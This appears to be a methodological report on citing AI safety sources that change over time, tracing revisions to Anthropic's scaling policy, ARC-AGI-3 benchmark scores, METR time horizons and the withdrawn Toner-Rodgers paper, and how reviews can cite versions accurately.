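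Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on which version of its policy applies. The promise was no longer in the policy when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Even under version 1.0, Anthropic could have argued that it had not broken the promise, because it had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed them. Lovely's larger complaint is that a commitment means little if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson replied that Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent.

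### The pledge to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic also committed to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making its systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

Version 2.1 kept the pledge in a more specific form. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had met that standard. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm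 without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the general pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

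The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, is more critical. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, its writer Gallagher argues that companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will weaken those rules under commercial pressure. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

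Anthropic and Gallagher both think that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic concludes that it should not promise to pause alone, while Gallagher concludes that companies should not set the standards. A reviewer can report this disagreement without deciding who is right, as long as the review describes the change in the policy's text accurately.

Even the statement "Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause" needs some care. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published with the new version but written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that the policy could easily have seemed more binding. The footnote in version 2.1 confirms the warning. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes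 the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place.

Anthropic also kept some narrower promises. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment applies until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also commits to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In any other case, it says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

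### When "Anthropic commits to" is true

| Claim in a review | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic commits to define ASL-4 evaluations before it trains an ASL-3 model. | True | False | False |
| Anthropic commits to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models. | True | True, with an exception that depends on other developers | False as a general claim |
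| Anthropic commits to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. | False | False | True |

A reviewer who writes "Anthropic commits to pause" has to recheck the sentence each time the company revises its policy. Giving the version and date keeps the sentence true after later revisions, as in "In version 1.0, in force from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause."

A major version number alone doesn't identify a policy's rules precisely enough. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff. Under version 3.4, it must share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of its regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted copy. A review that cites "version 3" for the older rule therefore misstates the current policy.

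Reviewers also need the version of a policy that applied at the time to judge whether a company kept its commitments. When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in the first version. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, so someone who checked the same evaluations against it would conclude that Anthropic had met its deadline months early.

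Reviewers also cannot rely on a company's own description of how important a change is. In version 2.1, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, including those with no link to a state. Anthropic calls this a minor revision to a footnote, while a commenter on Lovely's article called it a quiet weakening of the security requirements. Readers can use the redline to judge the change themselves.

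### What the version numbers leave out

A version number identifies a source reliably only if it refers to a single file. Anthropic's servers have held at least two PDFs marked "Version 2.1" and "Effective March 31, 2025". One lists the changelog on its contents page. The other, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), omits it there and gives different page numbers for several sections. Only one of the files has a stray link to a Google document. These differences would not affect a claim about Anthropic's commitments, and the changelog entry on ASL-N+1 is the same in both. But the files have different hashes, and a page number taken from one contents page may be wrong for the other file.

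Anthropic's accounts of the same change can differ. On its web page, Anthropic says that version 3.1 of its policy makes two minor updates, neither of which significantly changes the substance, and some smaller edits for style and clarity. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic lists three points for the same version and says that one involves "some substantive changes". A reviewer who wants to know what changed should read the redline as well as the summaries.

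Version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, has the least informative changelog entry. Anthropic describes the update only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post for the changes and the reasons (Anthropic, 2026). That post is an ordinary web page that the company could edit or move. Readers with both the old and new policies could still work out what changed, but they would have to compare the texts themselves because the version list has no redline.

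Anthropic has also revised its promises about publishing changes. In version 2.1, it promised to update the public policy before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Under version 3.4, it may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. It promises to keep the current policy on its website and to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document of safety goals, but it does not promise to keep old versions of the policy. All nine versions are on the page today, and a reviewer can easily save a copy of the one they cite.

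### Pages with no version number

Many company pages, including OpenAI's general safety page, have neither a version number nor a changelog. According to *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks changes to company policies, OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback from the page in May 2026 and modified three others. ConductAtlas says the shorter text still covers both subjects, and it rates the change as low in severity.

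This evidence is weaker than it looks because only paying subscribers can see the full comparison of the sentences. The public record has a hash for each of two captures, from 12 May and 24 May. Other readers can see that the hashes differ, but an unrelated change to the page might also explain that, so they have to trust the summary for what changed in the wording.

The date is doubtful as well. ConductAtlas says the change took effect on 24 May, but it captured the new text less than three minutes after midnight UTC that day, so OpenAI almost certainly made the change earlier, after the 12 May capture. Without independent copies of the page from before and after the edit, a review should say only that a commercial tracker recorded a change made between 12 and 24 May 2026. It should not say that OpenAI weakened its commitments, because even ConductAtlas does not claim that.

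A page without a version number can also mislead readers if nobody updates it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's ideas on AI safety, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. That description matched version 1.0 of the policy, but a reader who finds the statement now could easily take the commitment as current.

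Lovely handled an edit to his own article better. He added a notice that he had included a further response from Anthropic and clarified that a redline linked from the company's page discussed the ASL-4 change. Readers can see from the notice which part of his argument to recheck, but it has no date, unlike the notice on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card.

### Outside trackers

The Midas Project records changes to AI companies' safety policies, and what it sees as violations of them, on its Watchtower dashboard. The dashboard can alert reviewers to changes they would otherwise miss, but its entries include the group's judgements, so reviewers should check them against the policies themselves.

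Gallagher describes a dispute over the exact wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing unintended goals). OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. If OpenAI later clarifies the passage, readers will learn what rule the company wants, but they won't be able to tell from the new text whether the February wording was ambiguous.

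Trackers make mistakes too. xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a rule against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher writes that a later Grok model had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. She presumably means a dishonesty rate, since the threshold is for lying, and a reviewer who copied the phrase would reverse the meaning of the result.

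METR, an AI safety non-profit, compares company policies in a report that has dated versions. The original, from August 2024, covered three policies. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve, but its summary still has a sentence about what "all three policies" intend to do on accountability, apparently left over from the original. A reader who quoted that sentence as a finding about the twelve would be wrong about the number of policies, and possibly about their content.

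The comparison was also partly out of date within three months. METR counts Anthropic among eight companies whose policies have conditions for halting development, and cites version 2.2. That was correct in December 2025, but version 3.0 changed those conditions in February 2026. Because METR gives the version number, readers can see that Anthropic's entry needs rechecking. METR gives no version number for nine of the twelve policies, including xAI's. According to Gallagher, xAI's policy went from a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 to a fuller version in August.

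### What the law requires when a framework changes

In the passage that METR quotes, California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives reviewers an official explanation of the change. But the developer decides whether a change is material, and the law does not require it to keep the old framework online.

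The duty may also not cover the document that reviewers usually cite. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic confirms that it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents. If the law covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could drop the general pledge to pause from its better-known policy without owing the public a justification under SB 53, though it did publish one.

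New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by requiring a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterward. That would preserve the old text for an official investigation, but not necessarily for outside readers. The state has since amended the Act, so a review that describes this duty should check that it remains in the amended law and cite that version.

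Companies that choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include a version number, the date, and a changelog explaining what changed and why when they update their safety framework. Reviewers need these details to cite the framework. But companies send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and are expected to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The version number may therefore refer to a document that the public cannot read.

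These duties to record changes apply only to formal frameworks. They do not require a company to publish a changelog or keep the old wording when it edits an ordinary blog post or a general page like OpenAI's safety page.

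## Results revised between versions: the ARC-AGI-3 paper and METR's time horizons

According to arXiv's help page *To replace an article*, any change to a public paper creates a new version, whereas companies can edit an ordinary web page without numbering the change.

### What an arXiv link opens

A paper's plain arXiv address, like its DOI, opens the newest version, and adding "v1" or "v2" to the end of the address opens that version instead. arXiv labels old versions clearly. For example, the page for version 1 of *Preprint Déjà Vu* (Ginsparg, 2017), a commentary by arXiv's founder, gives that version's date, 13 June 2017, and the date of the latest version, 28 June. A reader who starts at the plain address has to look further down the page, in the submission history, to find earlier versions.

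On each paper's page, arXiv suggests citing the plain identifier, followed in brackets by a longer identifier "for this version". If an author copies only the plain identifier, readers who follow it will see the newest version at the time.

Readers can't tell from the version number what changed. *Submission Version Availability*, another arXiv help page, suggests that authors use the comments field to explain how their versions differ. In its example, version 1 is a long conference paper, version 2 is a shortened summary and version 3 is the journal version with extra data. The newest version is therefore not always a correction. A later version may lack the cited table, or it may be a withdrawal, which also counts as a version.

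Alerts can also miss revisions. arXiv's daily email does not list a paper's revisions after version 5, so a review team that relies on it would not hear about version 6.

Dates need similar care, because the first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month of the first submission, not of the version a reader has open. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a number from May but covers developments through June 2026, and its title page dates the latest version to 20 July. An arXiv number can also be later than the text's first publication. Ginsparg's commentary came out in a journal in October 2016, eight months before he posted it on arXiv.

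### One paper, two leading models

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark for comparing AI systems. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation built the benchmark, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports how four leading models did on 55 private games. The paper's first version, dated 27 March 2026, and its revision, dated 20 April, give different scores.

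| Model | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 (xAI) | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The Decoder, a news site, reported the March scores at the time, and its article still has them.

Between the two versions, ARC Prize changed how it calculates scores. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores 1% for that level.

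In March, the baseline was the second-best human player on each level. On 14 April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would change to the median player. ARC Prize had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100% overall.

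ARC Prize explains in its documentation that it finds the "median" by ranking the people who completed a level by their number of actions and, if an even number of people completed it, taking the higher of the two middle counts. If four people finish, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

Suppose four people finish a level in 10, 12, 20 and 30 actions, and a model needs 60. Under the March rule, the baseline is 12 actions and the model scores (12/60)², or 4%. Under the April rule, the baseline is 20 and the same play scores (20/60)², or about 11%.

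The change matters most on levels that many people complete, which are usually the early ones. Of the twelve people who played the public game sp80, at least ten finished the first level but only two finished the last. The baseline moves from second place to sixth when ten people finish a level, but stays at second place when only two do. Models that score below 1% overall probably complete few levels beyond the early ones, where the April rule is most lenient.

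This could explain why Opus 4.6 doubled its score. Because ARC Prize squares the ratio, a 41% higher baseline doubles the result. If the baselines rose by about that much on the levels Opus completed and hardly changed on Gemini's levels, the new rule alone could have put Opus ahead.

The new baseline cannot explain why GPT 5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, because it is never stricter than the old one and so can't give the same play a lower score. Rounding doesn't explain the fall either. ARC Prize appears to have rounded all the April scores to one decimal place, but that would have turned 0.26% into 0.30%.

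Neither ARC Prize's changelog nor the April post explains GPT 5.4's lower score. ARC Prize may have tested the models again, used different settings or changed some of the games. Alongside the scoring change, the changelog lists new versions of 15 games, with a code for each old and new version, but all 15 are public demonstration games, and the scores in the paper come from the hidden ones.

ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores marginally for humans and AI, by 0.5 percentage points. But no model in the table gained more than 0.25 points, and a gain of 0.5 would have taken Gemini to 0.87%. The estimate may be an average that includes human players, whose scores are far higher.

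### How two reviews can both be right

A review that used the March version could accurately report that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, while one that used the April version could accurately report that the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Both might cite "ARC Prize Foundation (2026), *ARC-AGI-3*". A legislator's aide who compared the two reviews would suspect a mistake. The plain link would open the April version, so she would probably conclude that the review using the March version was wrong.

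The April table makes that mistake more likely, because its caption still describes the scores as those of "frontier models at release". She could reasonably conclude that ARC Prize had published 0.50% in March. If each review had given the version and its date, she could have opened both texts and seen that both reviews were right.

Neither version is good evidence that either Gemini or Opus is the better model. Under the April version's weights, a model that completes the first of a game's five levels at human efficiency earns one fifteenth of that game's score, which adds about 0.12 percentage points to its total over 55 games. Gemini led by 0.12 points in March and Opus led by 0.10 in April, so each lead is roughly equal to one introductory level in one game. All four models scored below 1% in both versions, so a review that reported only this would have been correct with either.

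ARC Prize did not update all of the April version, so citing it correctly still takes some care. The section on scoring gives the median player as the baseline, but a later section on human efficiency still gives the second-best player as the baseline for official scores. A reviewer could quote the later section word for word, cite the right version and still describe the wrong rule. ARC Prize's changelog resolves the discrepancy by listing the old and new baselines side by side.

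The revision also affects comparisons with later models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's score is higher than any in the March version of the paper, but lower than Opus 4.6's in the April version. Opus 4.7's score is slightly below Opus 4.6's March score and less than half its April score. The April figures are probably the right comparison, since GPT-5.5's system card dates from late April, after the rule change.

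By September 2026, scores below 1% were out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and needed fewer actions than the human baseline. That baseline has been the median human player since April, but a reader who knew only the March version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper would think Astra had beaten the second-best player.

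### A finding that its author took back

ARC Prize changed its scoring rule, but each set of scores can still match what ARC Prize published at the time. The arXiv paper *The 17% Gap* is a stronger example because its author later rejected the main result and retitled the paper.

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, January 2026) examined 5,514 citations from 50 recent survey papers on AI. İlter's software could not match 17.0% of them to any existing document. He called these "phantom" citations and suggested that AI writing tools had found real titles but invented the details around them. That would be a worrying result for a review of AI safety evidence, which draws on surveys like these.

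İlter's paper, now called *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), reports that the 17.0% came largely from errors in his own software. He checked the same 50 surveys again and got a very different result.

| | *The 17% Gap* | *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software read the references | Text extracted from PDFs | The surveys' LaTeX source files |
| References examined | 5,514 | 9,281 |
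| Main result | 17.0% could not be matched to any document | 0.14% of checkable references were fabricated |

In the original audit, the program that extracted DOIs often included the text after a valid DOI, so the lookup failed. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. İlter also found that he could not reproduce his statistics for individual papers, and that a study period he had given as 16 months was actually four and a half.

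None of the 939 citations he had called phantoms was fabricated. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check, and the original audit had missed all of them. Nine were in surveys from which the old program had extracted nothing.

The original abstract gave readers some reason to doubt the 17.0%. In it, İlter attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to failures in reading and matching the citations, which leaves about 200 citations, or 3.7% of the total, that AI tools could have invented.

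The new result also comes from one author, who judged the unclear cases by hand. But he published evidence against his own earlier claim, which makes the correction more credible.

A review that reported the 17.0% accurately in February would now need a correction. If the reference specified "version 1", a reader could easily check the citation and would find the 17.0% as described. She would see from arXiv's label that a newer version exists, but not that the author no longer believes the result. To catch this, reviewers have to open the newest version too, at least before they publish and at each update.

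The change of title could also lead a review to count the same 50 surveys twice, because reference software that matches papers by title would treat the two versions as different papers. Software that matches by arXiv number would recognise a single paper, but might keep only one of its two titles and abstracts.

One copy of the paper's record mixes details from different versions. It has the new title and abstract but labels them version 1, dates them 27 January 2026 and links to the version 1 PDF. The label must be wrong, because the abstract discusses the mistakes in version 1. The date doesn't match version 1 either, since arXiv lists that version as submitted on 24 January. A reviewer who copied these details would cite the 0.14% and send readers to a PDF that reports 17.0%.

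### A results page that changes in place

METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many different lengths, fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where that chance is 50%.

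METR described the method in a paper, but it adds new measurements to a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates in place. METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how an estimate can change even when the model has not.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, on which the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, about 11% higher. The new set has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14.

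The uncertainty was far larger than the increase. The upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate, or about 21 hours, on the original tasks and 2.3 times the estimate, or about 12 hours, on the larger set. The estimate therefore rose by half an hour while the upper end fell by about nine hours. Even the newer estimate is partly guesswork, because METR had measured how long people took for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

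METR then found a mistake in the curve fitting's regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. In March, METR (2026) wrote that the fix had lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

| Basis of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 289 minutes |
| Larger set, before the fix | 320 minutes |
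| Larger set, if the fix took off 10% | 288 minutes |
| Larger set, if the fix took off 20% | 256 minutes |

The last two rows are arithmetic, not METR's estimates. If the fix had cut the estimate by 10%, it would have cancelled the whole increase from the larger set of tasks, and a 20% cut would have left the model more than half an hour below its original figure. A reviewer who wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.5 had passed five hours was right by METR's figures at the time, but any cut above 6.25% would have put the estimate below five hours.

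METR's results page lists Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1 but no separate version for the fix, so "Time Horizon 1.1" can refer to figures from before or after the fix. Similarly, "Version 2.1" can refer to two different PDFs of Anthropic's policy. A reviewer who cites a time horizon needs to give the figure's date as well as its version, and to save a copy of the page.

The fix is hard to date from METR's other documents. The March note calls it recent, but METR (2026), a progress report for February, already mentions "a modelling error correction", presumably the same one. METR links to its code and raw data from the results page. If a reviewer saved the data and recorded the code's commit identifier, others could recalculate the figure after METR had replaced it.

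A cut of this size would not overturn every claim about time horizons. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. Taking 20% off the latest figures would still leave nearly a fivefold increase, so a claim that horizons were rising fast is much safer than a claim that one model had reached a particular number of hours. The note's writer, one of the original paper's main authors, believes that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

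METR will probably revise its estimates further. By the time of its February report, the best models had nearly reached the limit of what even the larger set of tasks could measure, so METR would need longer tasks to test stronger models. Each new set of tasks could change the estimates for older models again.

### Keeping the details together

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by taking the title, date, figures and quotations from the same version of a source. This is hard because people often collect these details at different times. Someone may copy a figure from a PDF saved in March, let reference software fill in the title in June, and check a quotation on the live page the day before publication. Each detail can be accurate even if no single version of the source contains them all.

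| Mixed citation | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, measured against the median human player. | ARC Prize calculated the 0.37% with the second-best player as the baseline. |
| *The 17% Gap* found that 0.14% of references were fabricated. | İlter reported the 0.14% under the new title. |
| METR's results page, opened in May 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. | The 320 minutes date from January, before the fix. |

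For an arXiv paper, the reviewer can copy everything from the address that includes the version number, then check the address without the number for a newer version. If a newer version changes the claim, the review can report both, as in this example: "In version 1, dated 27 March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.37%. Its April revision gave 0.50% after a change to the scoring rule."

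Explaining why a figure changed is as important as reporting it, particularly in a living review. If one edition gave the best score as 0.37% and the next gave 0.50%, a policymaker might think that AI systems had improved by a third within weeks, even though both figures are for models already available in March. A review that replaced METR's January figures with the corrected ones could give the impression that a model had become less capable, when METR had only corrected its calculation.

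## A preprint disowned after governments had cited it

In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publicly disowned a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT PhD student in economics. By then, a research office of the US Congress and the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) had both cited it. Toner-Rodgers did not ask arXiv to withdraw the paper, even after MIT told him to. İlter, by contrast, corrected his own paper, and its newest version gives the reason.

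### What the paper claimed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists in the research lab of a large, unnamed US firm. According to the paper, the lab randomly divided its teams into three waves and, from May 2022, gave each wave in turn an AI tool that suggests new materials. This let Toner-Rodgers compare scientists who had the tool with similar ones still waiting for it. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and their new materials went into 17% more product prototypes.

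Output barely rose among the least productive third of the scientists but rose by 81% among the top tenth. Toner-Rodgers attributed the gap to how well scientists judged the tool's suggestions. The best scientists tested the promising ones first, while others wasted time on materials that did not work.

Results like these matter for forecasts of AI progress because if AI makes researchers much more productive, it may also speed up the research that produces better AI. Toner-Rodgers called his paper the first causal evidence of AI's impact on real-world research and development, so forecasters had few similar studies to weigh against it. But even a sound result from one materials lab would have been weak evidence about AI research. Toner-Rodgers suggested that his findings might apply to fields such as drug discovery, where scientists search a vast but well-defined set of possibilities.

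### What MIT disclosed

An outside computer scientist raised doubts about the paper in January 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Futurism. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, also took concerns to the university. MIT's confidential review followed in early February.

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, says that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. In the same statement, Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was affecting discussions and projections of AI's effects on science, even though it had not been formally published.

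MIT cited student privacy laws and its own policy in declining to disclose what was wrong with the data. It referred to "misconduct" without describing any. Reviewers can therefore report that MIT has no confidence in the study, but they should not claim that the author invented the experiment. MIT's statement is also not evidence that AI tools fail to help scientists. Reviewers who had no other study on the question now have none to rely on.

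### How two official documents used the paper

Stanford's web page *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the ECB and the Congressional Research Service referred to the paper. Both did so after MIT had begun its review but before MIT made a public statement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (27 March 2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, used the paper as one of its three case studies. It gave the 44% figure and reported that the scientists who were already best at choosing ideas gained the most. It called the paper "a study" and did not mention that it was a preprint.

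The paper also shaped the briefing's summary. In the other two studies, of software developers and customer service agents, AI tools helped less experienced workers more. The Congressional Research Service attributed the different result for materials scientists to differences between the tools, and concluded that the contrast highlighted "how much is still unknown about which workers will be most affected".

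After MIT's statement, the Congressional Research Service issued version 2. It removed the study, changed "three" case studies to "two", and rewrote the summary. In a note at the end, the Service named the paper, explained that an earlier version had summarised it, and quoted the warning that the paper's findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics".

This is a good correction, but the new summary still concludes that the findings highlight how much is unknown about which workers AI will affect most. The original reason for that conclusion was disagreement between the studies, and the two that remain agree that less experienced workers gained more. The conclusion may well be right anyway, because two studies are too few to settle the matter.

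The date of the correction is slightly unclear too. Version 2 is marked "Updated May 16, 2025", the day of MIT's statement, but its digital signature dates from 20 May. The signature on version 1 matches its cover date. Congressional staff who downloaded the briefing on 18 May may therefore have received the old text. EveryCRSReport, an independent archive, still has both versions.

The ECB used the paper more briefly. In *The transformative power of AI*, a speech on 1 April, the bank's president argued that AI helped lower-skilled workers most in early studies, but that in newer studies of more complex tasks, high performers benefit disproportionately and some less productive workers don't improve at all (Lagarde, 2025). She cited Toner-Rodgers on scientific research and two other papers on running a business and investing. From this she concluded that inequality in the labour market was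 likely to increase.

The ECB's page for the speech still had the footnote in July 2026, with no correction. A speech is a record of what someone said, so the ECB had good reason not to rewrite it, but it could have added a dated note under the footnote. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger who had written about the paper, similarly put a postscript about MIT's statement above his original post.

### What happens when arXiv withdraws a paper

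Authors can delete a submission before arXiv makes it public, but not afterwards. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, an author who wants to withdraw a public paper opens a form from their user page and gives a specific reason, which arXiv publishes. arXiv does not accept some reasons, such as that a journal has published the paper or that a new version is on the way.

If arXiv accepts the request, it creates a new version with no PDF. A reader who follows the plain link then sees that the paper has been withdrawn, by whom and why. Earlier versions stay available in full, under a notice that the current version has been withdrawn. arXiv keeps them because it regards every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record (*Submission Version Availability*).

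As MIT understood the procedure, only authors could request a withdrawal. It had directed Toner-Rodgers to submit a request, but he had not done so, so MIT asked arXiv directly to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv's administrators did so on 20 May, four days after MIT's statement. Their notice gives the reason as "concerns about the validity of the data and incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements". An institutional review board is a committee that checks the ethics of research on people.

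According to a footnote in version 1, which gives an approval number, MIT's committee approved the survey of scientists. A reader with only that version would therefore get a different impression of the ethics approval. It is unclear from the administrators' short notice whether that approval was missing, incomplete or for only part of the study.

The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode about the paper, now has an editor's note saying that arXiv "has removed it from its archive". If arXiv followed its usual rules, version 1 is still readable and the note is misleading. But arXiv's help page describes only withdrawals by authors, so a reviewer should check that version 1 opens and save a copy.

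A withdrawn paper isn't always wrong. If authors merge two short papers into one, arXiv withdraws the leftover paper with a note pointing to the longer one. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and sorted the reasons into ten categories, from critical errors to breaches of policy. A reviewer has to read the reason before deciding whether to drop the study.

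### Copies without the notice

arXiv can put a notice only on its own pages, and a reader may find the paper elsewhere.

| Where a reader finds the paper | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The plain arXiv link | A withdrawal notice with the reason, and no PDF |
| IDEAS, an index of economics papers | The full abstract, no notice, and a suggested citation ending "revised May 2025" |
| EconPapers, another index of economics papers | The full abstract, no notice, and a link to the "Latest version" |
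| Cassyni, a site for research seminars | A title beginning "(WITHDRAWN)" and a link to MIT's statement |

The Toner-Rodgers entry on IDEAS is the most misleading. The index evidently recorded the withdrawal as a revision, so a reader could easily assume that the author had improved the paper in May 2025. The EconPapers entry doesn't show the withdrawal either, and a copy saved in January 2026 still presents the 44% as a finding. By contrast, the title of the Toner-Rodgers seminar on Cassyni mentions the withdrawal.

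The Congressional Research Service linked to a PDF on Toner-Rodgers's personal website rather than to arXiv. So did the footnote in the copy of Lagarde's speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. arXiv could not post a notice on that website. The corrected congressional briefing still links to the personal website, but it also links to MIT's statement.

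It is also unclear which version each of them read. Lagarde's footnote dates the paper to 27 November 2024, while arXiv's record dates version 1 to 21 December. MIT and The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* both put the arXiv posting in November. Most likely, the paper first circulated on the author's website and people later confused the two dates. If so, Lagarde's speechwriters may have used a draft that was never on arXiv.

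The list of related documents on Stanford's page is also out of date. It includes the congressional briefing of 27 March but does not mention the correction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Congress's researchers had kept the study in the briefing.

### How medical reviews handle retracted studies

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, requires its reviewers to look for retraction notices and corrections to the studies they include. Its policy also lets them leave out a study whose data or findings raise serious doubts while they ask its authors for an explanation, even if no journal has retracted it. Under a similar rule, an AI review could have dropped the Toner-Rodgers paper on 16 May without waiting for arXiv. The rule would not have helped in March, when the doubts were still confidential.

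The PRISMA checklist has no separate item on retractions. It does ask reviewers to list excluded studies that seemed to qualify, and to explain why they excluded them. A withdrawn study fits well in that list, because later readers can see that the team knew about it and left it out on purpose.

Medical reviewers also have software that warns them about retractions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) described a database of more than 37,000 retractions. Reference managers such as Zotero use it to alert people automatically when a paper in their library has been retracted. Retraction Watch reported that by May 2025 the database had more than 59,000 entries and had become part of Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs.

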